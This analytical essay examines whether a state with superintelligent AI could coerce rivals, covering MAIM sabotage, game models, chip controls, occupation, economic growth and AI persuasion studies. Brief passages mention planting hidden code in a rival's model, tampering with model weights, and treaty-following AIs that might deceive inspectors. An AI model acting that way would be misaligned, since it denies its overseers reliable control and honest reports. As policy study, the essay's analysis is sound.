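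Qing Yuan treats the explosion as a danger to everyone that no country can handle alone. The article criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and recommends starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It does not discuss what would happen if one state got there first. If the article reflects Chinese policy, Beijing might respond to an American claim of superintelligence by asking whether the Americans could control it, a sensible question that a threat would not answer. The day after meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's brief record of the meeting gives little detail.

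Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. These positions are compatible, but they suggest that official opinion is unsettled and may change quickly.

Chinese officials seem more certain about AI they have seen working. According to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in April that AI's use in the war with Iran, including to identify targets and combine intelligence, showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. If Beijing judges AI by seeing it used, an American leader might convince it that new AI weapons work by using them against a third country. But this would also let China study the weapons before it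 faced any demand.

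## What would rivals do before the monopoly was complete?

If the Chinese government became convinced that the United States was about to gain a monopoly on decisive AI, it could try to wreck the American project while the lead was still small, rather than wait for an ultimatum. Political scientists call this preventive action, which means attacking or sabotaging a rival now to avoid being much weaker later. Some Americans proposed it against the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. In an AI race, the state that is behind may have more reason to try it than the state that is ahead.

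### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, asked why states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that will soon be strong enough to take what it wants cannot credibly promise not to. Its weaker neighbour knows that the stronger state will be able to rewrite any deal, so it may fight while it still has a chance. This can happen even if both sides agree about the odds and neither is especially aggressive.

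Robert Powell developed the argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep the peace by making concessions. If power shifts so much and so fast that no concession the rising state can make now would compensate its rival for being weaker later, bargaining breaks down. The sudden arrival of superintelligence would shift power about as much and as fast as anyone has imagined.

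In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oscar Delaney doubts that anything Washington said or did before becoming dominant would bind it afterwards, because foreign pressure would no longer work. He does suggest one unusual option, which is for the United States to write into its AI's specification that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. This would constrain the AI itself as well as the US government. But Beijing would have to verify the rule and trust that nobody was training another model elsewhere, and Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit.

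He also points out that a dominant America might not find it worthwhile to crush China, since it would lose trade, divert resources from its own boom and perhaps risk being hit by a few surviving Chinese warheads. That prediction is sensible, but a Chinese leader who relied on it would be risking his government.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a lagging state has to weigh. Let L be what it would lose if the leader completed its monopoly, b the chance it gives to that happening, w the chance that an attack would prevent it, and K the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If a failed attack costs it nothing beyond K, attacking pays when

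b × w × L > K

Suppose L, the state's expected loss from the monopoly, is 90. If missile strikes have a 50% chance of success and launching them would lose the state 30, they are worthwhile only if the state thinks the monopoly is more than 67% likely. If a cyberattack has a 30% chance of success and launching it would lose the state 5, it is worthwhile when that likelihood is above 19%. A believable promise would lower L. If L fell to 20, missile strikes would not be worthwhile even if the state were certain the monopoly was coming, but the cyberattack would still be slightly worthwhile.

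### A false belief is enough

The formula uses the state's belief about the monopoly, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this the main point of his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that the real pace of progress matters less for peace than leaders' beliefs about it. A government that wrongly thought its rival was months from dominance would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

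In RAND's exercises on a race to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). This is some evidence, but exercises only show what people advise when no lives are at stake.

Because Fearon thinks nuclear powers could still resist a state with AGI, he sees less reason for extreme measures to keep another country from getting it first. If leaders in Beijing and Washington agreed with him, L would be small and preventive attacks would make little sense. But neither government has much control over what the other believes. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do, but notes that the American government has little influence on the subject compared with companies that want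 investors to have very high expectations.

A state that hopes to dictate terms will find his advice hard to follow, because its rival has to believe in its superiority. If the state convinces its rival too early, the rival has a reason to attack before that superiority exists.

The side that is behind has options besides preventive attack. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they had learned, and then put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A state that already had AGI might also be tempted to attack others' projects to keep its lead.

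### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang turned this danger into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state's bid for unilateral dominance in AI to meet sabotage from its rivals, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe roughly this sequence of measures:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
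2. Insiders or hackers quietly tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the quarrel becomes an ordinary great-power crisis.

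Delaney extends the list to frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would ruin electronics across much of the United States. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to deter because a rival would have reason to act however the project turned out. If the leader lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Frontier AI also depends on large, delicate facilities that are much easier to disrupt than to build. They argue that a government that knew this would not try to seize dominance. They compare the standoff to mutually assured destruction and think something like it already exists.

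In Schelling's terms, the threat of sabotage is closer to compellence than to deterrence, because the AI programmes are already running and the threatened state would have to slow down. The weaker state would be trying to compel the stronger one, and would face the usual difficulties of making its demand clear and its promise to stop believable. The sabotage itself is brute force, because corrupting a training run would gain the laggard time whether or not the leader agreed to anything.

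### Would the sabotage threat work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither could trust its intelligence about the other's progress enough to start a war over it, and no obvious threshold would tell them when to act. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then stop any attack. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first at any time, whereas mutually assured destruction made striking first pointless. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

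The objection about the number of targets is strong if the aim is to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but weaker if it is to delay one project. Delaney, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers that the computing power for frontier AI is concentrated in a few places and relatively easy to sabotage. Hardening the sites or spreading the training over many of them would slow the leader down. China might also plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving Washington unsure whether to trust its own AI with weapons.

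The replies to the objection about the missing threshold are reasonable but incomplete. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, and the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. An attacker could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show what it would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. But an AI programme can grow a little every week, with no definite moment like an aircraft crossing a border, and Delaney accepts that the United States could advance in steps too small to provoke a response.

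The most serious doubt may be whether rivals would dare to attack the leading project. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Stuxnet, malicious code that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union hinted at doing so in 1969, but neither did. This record makes covert sabotage of an American AI project quite believable and missile strikes on the United States much less so.

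Mueller describes the same divide from the defender's side. Nuclear weapons probably deter large attacks on American AI, but some attacks must be small and ambiguous enough not to bring a nuclear response. An attacker that expects to stay hidden may be very hard to deter by threatening retaliation. The attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage. But a state losing the race might accept a fight that damaged both sides' AI programmes, since the leader has more to lose.

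Delaney puts numbers on his overall judgement by splitting MAIM into three claims:

| Claim | His odds |
|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as advertised. They also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, an outcome he does not dwell on. These are one analyst's guesses, but on his figures a serious, unresolved conflict is not much less likely than the stable outcome.

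### The assumptions behind a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They reason that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might consider a limited attack on it less dangerous than letting it finish.

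They see only three ways for a race to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the main reason for America to race would disappear. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would need. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to be careful. Spying does not solve the problem, because the American lead shrinks if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

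A state that got through all this would still face two dangers at home. An advantage large enough to beat every army would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. The few people who did control it would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, making a coup much easier.

This is a strong reply to anyone who confidently holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who thinks China underrates superintelligence today but will recognize its importance in three years, and who wants to act before then. Chinese officials' views are unsettled enough to make that position possible, but anyone relying on it would be gambling that a foreign government stays confused.

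Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Payoff to each state |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 and 10 |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 and 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor inspections could be good enough. But this result depends on the low value assigned to racing alone. If a government thought it could control superintelligence and use it to win, and valued that outcome at 9.5 instead of 2, it would need to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it valued that outcome above 10, it would race whatever its rival did.

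### What the game models add

Two RAND studies examine the same choice more formally. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls below half, to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of accidents, misuse or war.

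The outcome then depends on whether the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than c. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

In the middle column, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The right-hand column has two equilibria, outcomes that neither country would leave on its own. Neither gains by accelerating if both are careful, or by stopping alone if both are accelerating. An agreement to be careful can then work, provided each side can check on the other.

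A monopoly would make B very small, which widens the gap between first and second place and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. So the more decisive governments expect AI to be, the more dangerous it must look before they will slow down together.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose over many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unknown time. Cooperation is easier when careful development yields more than accelerating in the meantime and AGI seems far off. In the example with a shared cost of 10, suppose that each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating to keep cooperation stable. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early, before anyone thinks AGI is near.

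These models assume that both countries see the same risks and that neither attacks the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) drops the second assumption. In the paper's basic game, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but in the dominant equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

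Root's equilibrium is close to what MAIM describes, except that both sides carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make it unnecessary.

### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making preventive attacks pointless instead. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive however the technology developed, without trying to win the race or slow it. This "rideout" strategy is inspired by the secure second strike of the Cold War.

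Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He is less worried about a sudden monopoly than Hendrycks because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country could impose its will.

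If he is right, resilience is clearly the better policy, because it also protects against accidents and terrorists. But if he is wrong, hardening the leader's data centres could frighten a rival by removing its last chance to stop the project. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM would instead want data centres far from cities, with security loose enough for rivals to see in and sabotage them without killing many people. Mueller acknowledges the conflict, since a state cannot make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its enemies. He thinks some measures avoid this conflict, such as better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack.

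### Chips and rare earths

States have already used their control over AI inputs against rivals. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It aimed to deny China a capability and named no concession that Beijing could make to have the controls lifted, so the controls were closer to brute force than to coercion.

The export controls have partly succeeded in denying China chips. Chinese developers complain that they have too few, and Delaney thinks the shortage might keep China behind even if it stole the best American models. But Chinese companies still produce models that trail the American ones by only months. The controls have not compelled any evident change in China's AI policy. Beijing spent more on its own chip industry, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that Washington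 was willing to sell.

China's own leverage did more to change American policy. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and much else. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve exports faster, and Washington lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. In July Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the deal on magnets.

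In a second round that autumn, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and on 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls that covered even foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, the two sides suspended their new restrictions for a year, and Trump halved one of his tariffs.

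These bargains are a fair example of successful compellence by the country that was behind in AI. China's demands were limited, it could lift its pressure, and Washington could comply quickly. How much the pressure mattered is unclear, because Nvidia had lobbied hard to sell the H20 and Trump wanted a trade deal anyway. China did not get everything it wanted, since Washington kept its controls on the best chips. The United States also tried to escape the pressure, as targets usually do, and in July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner.

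The latest American measure returns to denial. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. That would be a real loss of capability, but the forecast came only about two weeks after the rule took effect, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to sound alarmed.

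Denying a rival something essential can also provoke the preventive attack the leader wants to avoid. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and it insisted that Japan withdraw from China. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in reserve. Its leaders doubted they could win a long war against America, but they expected to grow weaker every month they waited, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel much the same. Today's China is far less cornered, because it makes some of its own chips, has models close behind the best and dominates the supply of rare earths. It would be closer to Japan's position if it lost those advantages and still believed that the winner of the race would rule it.

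## Could the leader get its way without threats?

Coercion fails if its target refuses to comply, so the best reply to doubts about it is that a strong enough leader would not need threats. It could wreck a rival's AI programme or army, outgrow every other economy, pay governments to accept limits on AI, or change what their people want.

### Force

The most tempting use of force would be to disable a rival's AI programme, because the leader could do so without having to govern the rival. If the leader destroyed the rival's largest data centres and chip factories, and did so again whenever the rival rebuilt them, the rival would fall further behind with or without its consent. Destroying a nuclear power's army would be far more dangerous unless the leader could also eliminate its nuclear weapons.

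Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overrate what intelligence can do in war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he expects the first state with AGI to gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than talk of wonder weapons suggests. One reason is that a competent enemy avoids being predictable. If an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender tosses a coin to decide where to put its only reserve force, even a very clever attacker will meet the reserve half the time.

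Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans tricked the Allies into sending their forces to the Low Countries and then attacked through the Ardennes. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be risky.

The coin toss protects the defender only if the reserve can stop the attack. An attacker with much better weapons might break through wherever the reserve was, and one that could read the defender's messages might learn its location. Weisiger's other main point partly answers this. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long. An army built around AGI would have to replace its machines constantly, so its factories would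 limit what its intelligence could achieve. This is a good argument about the leader's first year or two, but it is weaker against the leader Aschenbrenner imagines, whose robot factories have had time to multiply.

Weisiger is less convincing when he writes that an AGI's cyberattacks would have no reliable way past an air gap, which means keeping a computer off all outside networks. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuge controls that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks. He is right, though, that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet, so a leader that relied on sabotage would probably have to continue it for as long as it wanted to keep its rival behind.

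### Holding a country afterwards

American troops took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then fought insurgents in Iraq for years. The Taliban lost Afghanistan's cities within about two months in 2001 but retook Kabul in August 2021. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to install the governments it wanted for reasons other than a shortage of military power. The Nation (2026) similarly argues that earlier technological "miracles", from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to precision strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, did not achieve American objectives.

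Supporters of the AI argument could reply that all these occupations depended on human soldiers. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that ratio, Iraq, with about 25 million people, needed 500,000, far more than the Americans and their allies ever sent. China, with 1.4 billion people, would need 28 million, about twenty times the number of Americans on active military duty. If robots could do the job at a hypothetical price of $20,000 each, 28 million of them would cost $560 billion, less than the United States spends on its military in a year.

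The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robots may also follow orders human soldiers would balk at, and that governments may find it cheap to identify and destroy dissenters. East Germany shows how much this could matter. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for some 16 million people. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces held their fire, though machines might have fired. The regime collapsed within months.

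According to the essay, individual hackers and saboteurs would also still be able to disrupt large systems, and an occupied industrial country would have many of both. The occupier would be least vulnerable if AI ran the power stations, tax offices and courts as well as the police, because it would then need very little from the population. Automation would therefore make Iraq and Afghanistan much weaker evidence that occupiers cannot keep order.

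It would help less with the Americans' other problem, which was building governments that could survive without them. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make such governments harder to build, because people who suspected that every message favouring the occupier came from a machine would resist more stubbornly. The leader would then have to stay indefinitely, and its own citizens would have to accept running a police state abroad.

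### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anybody. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leader in AI could end up producing almost everything.

Under ordinary growth this doesn't happen. If two economies both double every 30 years, their relative sizes never change. After AGI, however, a country could turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers. Forethought thinks growth might then keep accelerating. It models this by making an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives

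Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k sets how strongly the economy's size speeds up growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

Suppose the world's output is 100, the leader produces 60 of it, and trade stops between the leader and everyone else. If k is 0.001, an invented value, the leader's economy at first grows 6% a year and the rest of the world's grows 4%.

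| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 9% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |

Very little seems to happen for ten years, and then the leader takes nearly everything. The formula makes the leader's output infinite after about 17 years, so the last rows show only the trend.

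The leader pulls ahead here because it starts with more than half of the world's output. The United States has only about a quarter. If the other 75% formed a single trading bloc, the American share would fall to about 10% in ten years under the same formula. So the leader first has to get above half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the total (200 against 75). But Britain's share peaked at around a tenth, so its example is better evidence for the speed of the rise than for one country producing most of the world's goods. The United States and its allies, as a bloc, already produce more than half.

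Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious obstacle to the United States outgrowing the rest of the world, because a country that is behind can copy what the leader had to discover. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. Foreigners can also take apart any robot or phone they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would make a great deal of money by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but those robots would be in Germany. Washington would have to stop its own companies from making sales like these.

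The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest, and says the administration is seeking dominance partly through technology exports. Exports would earn the United States money and influence, but they would also help other countries catch up.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the discussion site LessWrong thinks leaks would mostly stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. He concludes that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. This is a good point about spies, but secrets could also leak through products, which the leader has to sell if it wants to trade.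 Assuming no attack is also a big condition, since a rival watching the leader's share of world output climb year after year would have time to attack. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis.

Rivals might not obey even a leader that succeeded. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and Stalin still refused its demands on Eastern Europe. A nuclear power with 1% of the world's output could still govern itself as it liked, but it would lose its influence abroad and its share of anything the leader could claim first. Forethought's example is space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A leader that took most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead might make its lead permanent without needing its rivals to agree to anything.

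### Paying for agreement

The leader could also offer other countries something they want. Amodei's coalition of democracies would work partly this way. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, defend each other against hostile AI, and coordinate on matters such as drug approval so that new medicines reached everyone faster. They would deny the chips and machines to adversaries.

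An inducement can persuade a state to comply when a threat alone cannot. In the model of a weak state's choice used earlier, a target that faced a believable threat and a doubtful promise lost 80 by complying and 60 by defying, so it defied. Benefits worth more than 20 would lead it to comply. But if the target saw a 40% chance that the benefits would stop once it had complied, it would count on only 60% of them, and the leader would have to promise benefits worth more than 33.

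Amodei's offer is most attractive to countries that need little persuading. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. That would be a modest condition for Canada, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the tools it uses to stay in power. So the coalition might win over most undecided countries but leave out the rival that matters most, and its ban on selling chips to outsiders would give that rival another grievance.

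Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes an offer that a rival could accept without changing its government. In *Coercive Cooperation* he argues that advanced AI could design and build defences so good that neither side could conquer the other. Both sides would also be very rich. He values this outcome at 95 for each side, compared with 100 for winning a contest for domination and −100 for losing it.

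On those numbers, a state with a probability p of winning expects 100p − 100(1 − p) from the contest. That exceeds 95 only if p is above 97.5%, so even a 3% chance of losing should make it prefer cooperation. But the argument is weakest for a leader that already has a monopoly. If it is 99% sure of winning, it expects 98 from domination, which is more than the 95 from cooperation. Drexler also concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. A Chinese leader thinking about Taiwan might not accept his figures.

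Despite the title, Drexler wants to rely on warnings more than threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment that the threatener might prefer not to carry out. A warning describes what will follow anyway, such as the danger of an uncontrolled arms race. One side would press the other to see that cooperation was in its own interest, and would expect some of the other side's officials to agree. This approach avoids much of the credibility problem. But it requires both sides to believe that near-perfect defences are possible, and Drexler admits that hardly anyone discusses them.

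### Could AI make promises checkable?

The assurance problem affects gifts as much as threats, because a target that complies still has to trust the leader afterwards. Some researchers hope that AI will reduce the need for that trust. Arms control offers a good precedent for replacing trust with inspection. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

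Researchers have proposed several ways to do something similar for AI:

- MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests tracking the world's AI chips, partly through visits to data centres, and checking that nobody is using them for large training runs.
- *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the checks into the chips themselves, so that each state could prove it was following agreed rules.
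- *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions except where those would breach a treaty.

The case for such tools is strong when rivals are roughly equal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, explains that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether others are limiting theirs. It also says that researchers have examined few of the practical questions in detail.

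These methods are much better at checking a follower's promise than a leader's. Counting chips can show whether China has stopped training large models, but it can't assure Beijing that an America with superintelligence will leave it alone for the next thirty years. The chip proposal also has no direct way to punish cheating. Other states would respond by ceasing to comply, which would frighten an equal but might not trouble a state already far ahead.

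Treaty-following agents come closer to solving the problem because they would restrict what the leader could do with its power. But, as with Delaney's idea of a rule in the AI's specification, the follower would have to trust that the leader had no other AI without the restriction. The restriction might also fail, because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* notes, training does not always produce the behaviour a developer intends. The follower would be inspecting systems more capable than its own, and they might deceive it.

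A promise is easiest to check before the leader gets far ahead, when the leader has less reason to make one. After that, the most believable assurance would be one the leader could not take back, such as letting the rival keep a secure second-strike capability or run its own advanced AI. Either would mean giving up part of the monopoly.

### Persuasion

If AI could make foreigners want what the leader wants, the leader would not need to threaten them. Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive once somebody is talking to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had leading AI models try to win their support for causes such as nuclear disarmament. In one of the two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage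 points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters to use for their own purposes. The voters had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

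| | Shift in views | Estimated shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden argument seldom reached users, and it did little to persuade those it reached. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. This was despite the researchers picking a subject with many natural openings and changing the platform to create more. The estimated effect on the users it reached was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Users also rated the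 chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment studied one policy, in one country, with a deliberately restrained chatbot, so a determined government with a better model could probably do more. But even a more capable AI would have few opportunities to persuade people. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. China blocks most foreign chatbots, so the leader would reach even fewer people there.

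Actual influence operations have had modest results too. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources who described a classified assessment in which American spy agencies found no sign that foreign meddling in that year's presidential election had worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that invented a research institute in Israel, filled its website with copied academic articles and used ChatGPT to promote it. Most of the operation's social media posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

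A Chinese-linked operation is more relevant to an AI race because it tried to slow the leader down. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. The company found no sign that the campaign spread beyond the operators' own accounts. However, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and a skilful one might go unnoticed.

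The risk may grow as people rely more on AI for facts. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russian-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Because the tools spread the claims, the operation did not have to persuade users one at a time.

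Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI got people to act mainly when they already sympathised with the cause, but changed minds mainly among those who did not. This suggests that a leader would get further by organising a rival's dissidents than by converting its loyalists. A few officials might matter more than the public, since an AI could study each one and look for something to offer or threaten, but none of this evidence tests that possibility. Weisiger doubts that any wording could persuade policymakers or soldiers to act against their core interests.

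### Would the leader act as one?

All these routes assume the leader acts with a single purpose. But in the United States, private companies own the best models, and they want customers. Forethought thinks competition among them would spread the technology even if Washington wanted to hoard it. Washington can overrule the companies, as it did when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but to stop the spread it would have to do so constantly, at great expense to the US economy.

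A single company might become the leader instead. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion worth of machines able to copy themselves. If the machines doubled every month for nine months, the firm would own $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in. But a company would be better than a country at refusing trades that helped its competitors.

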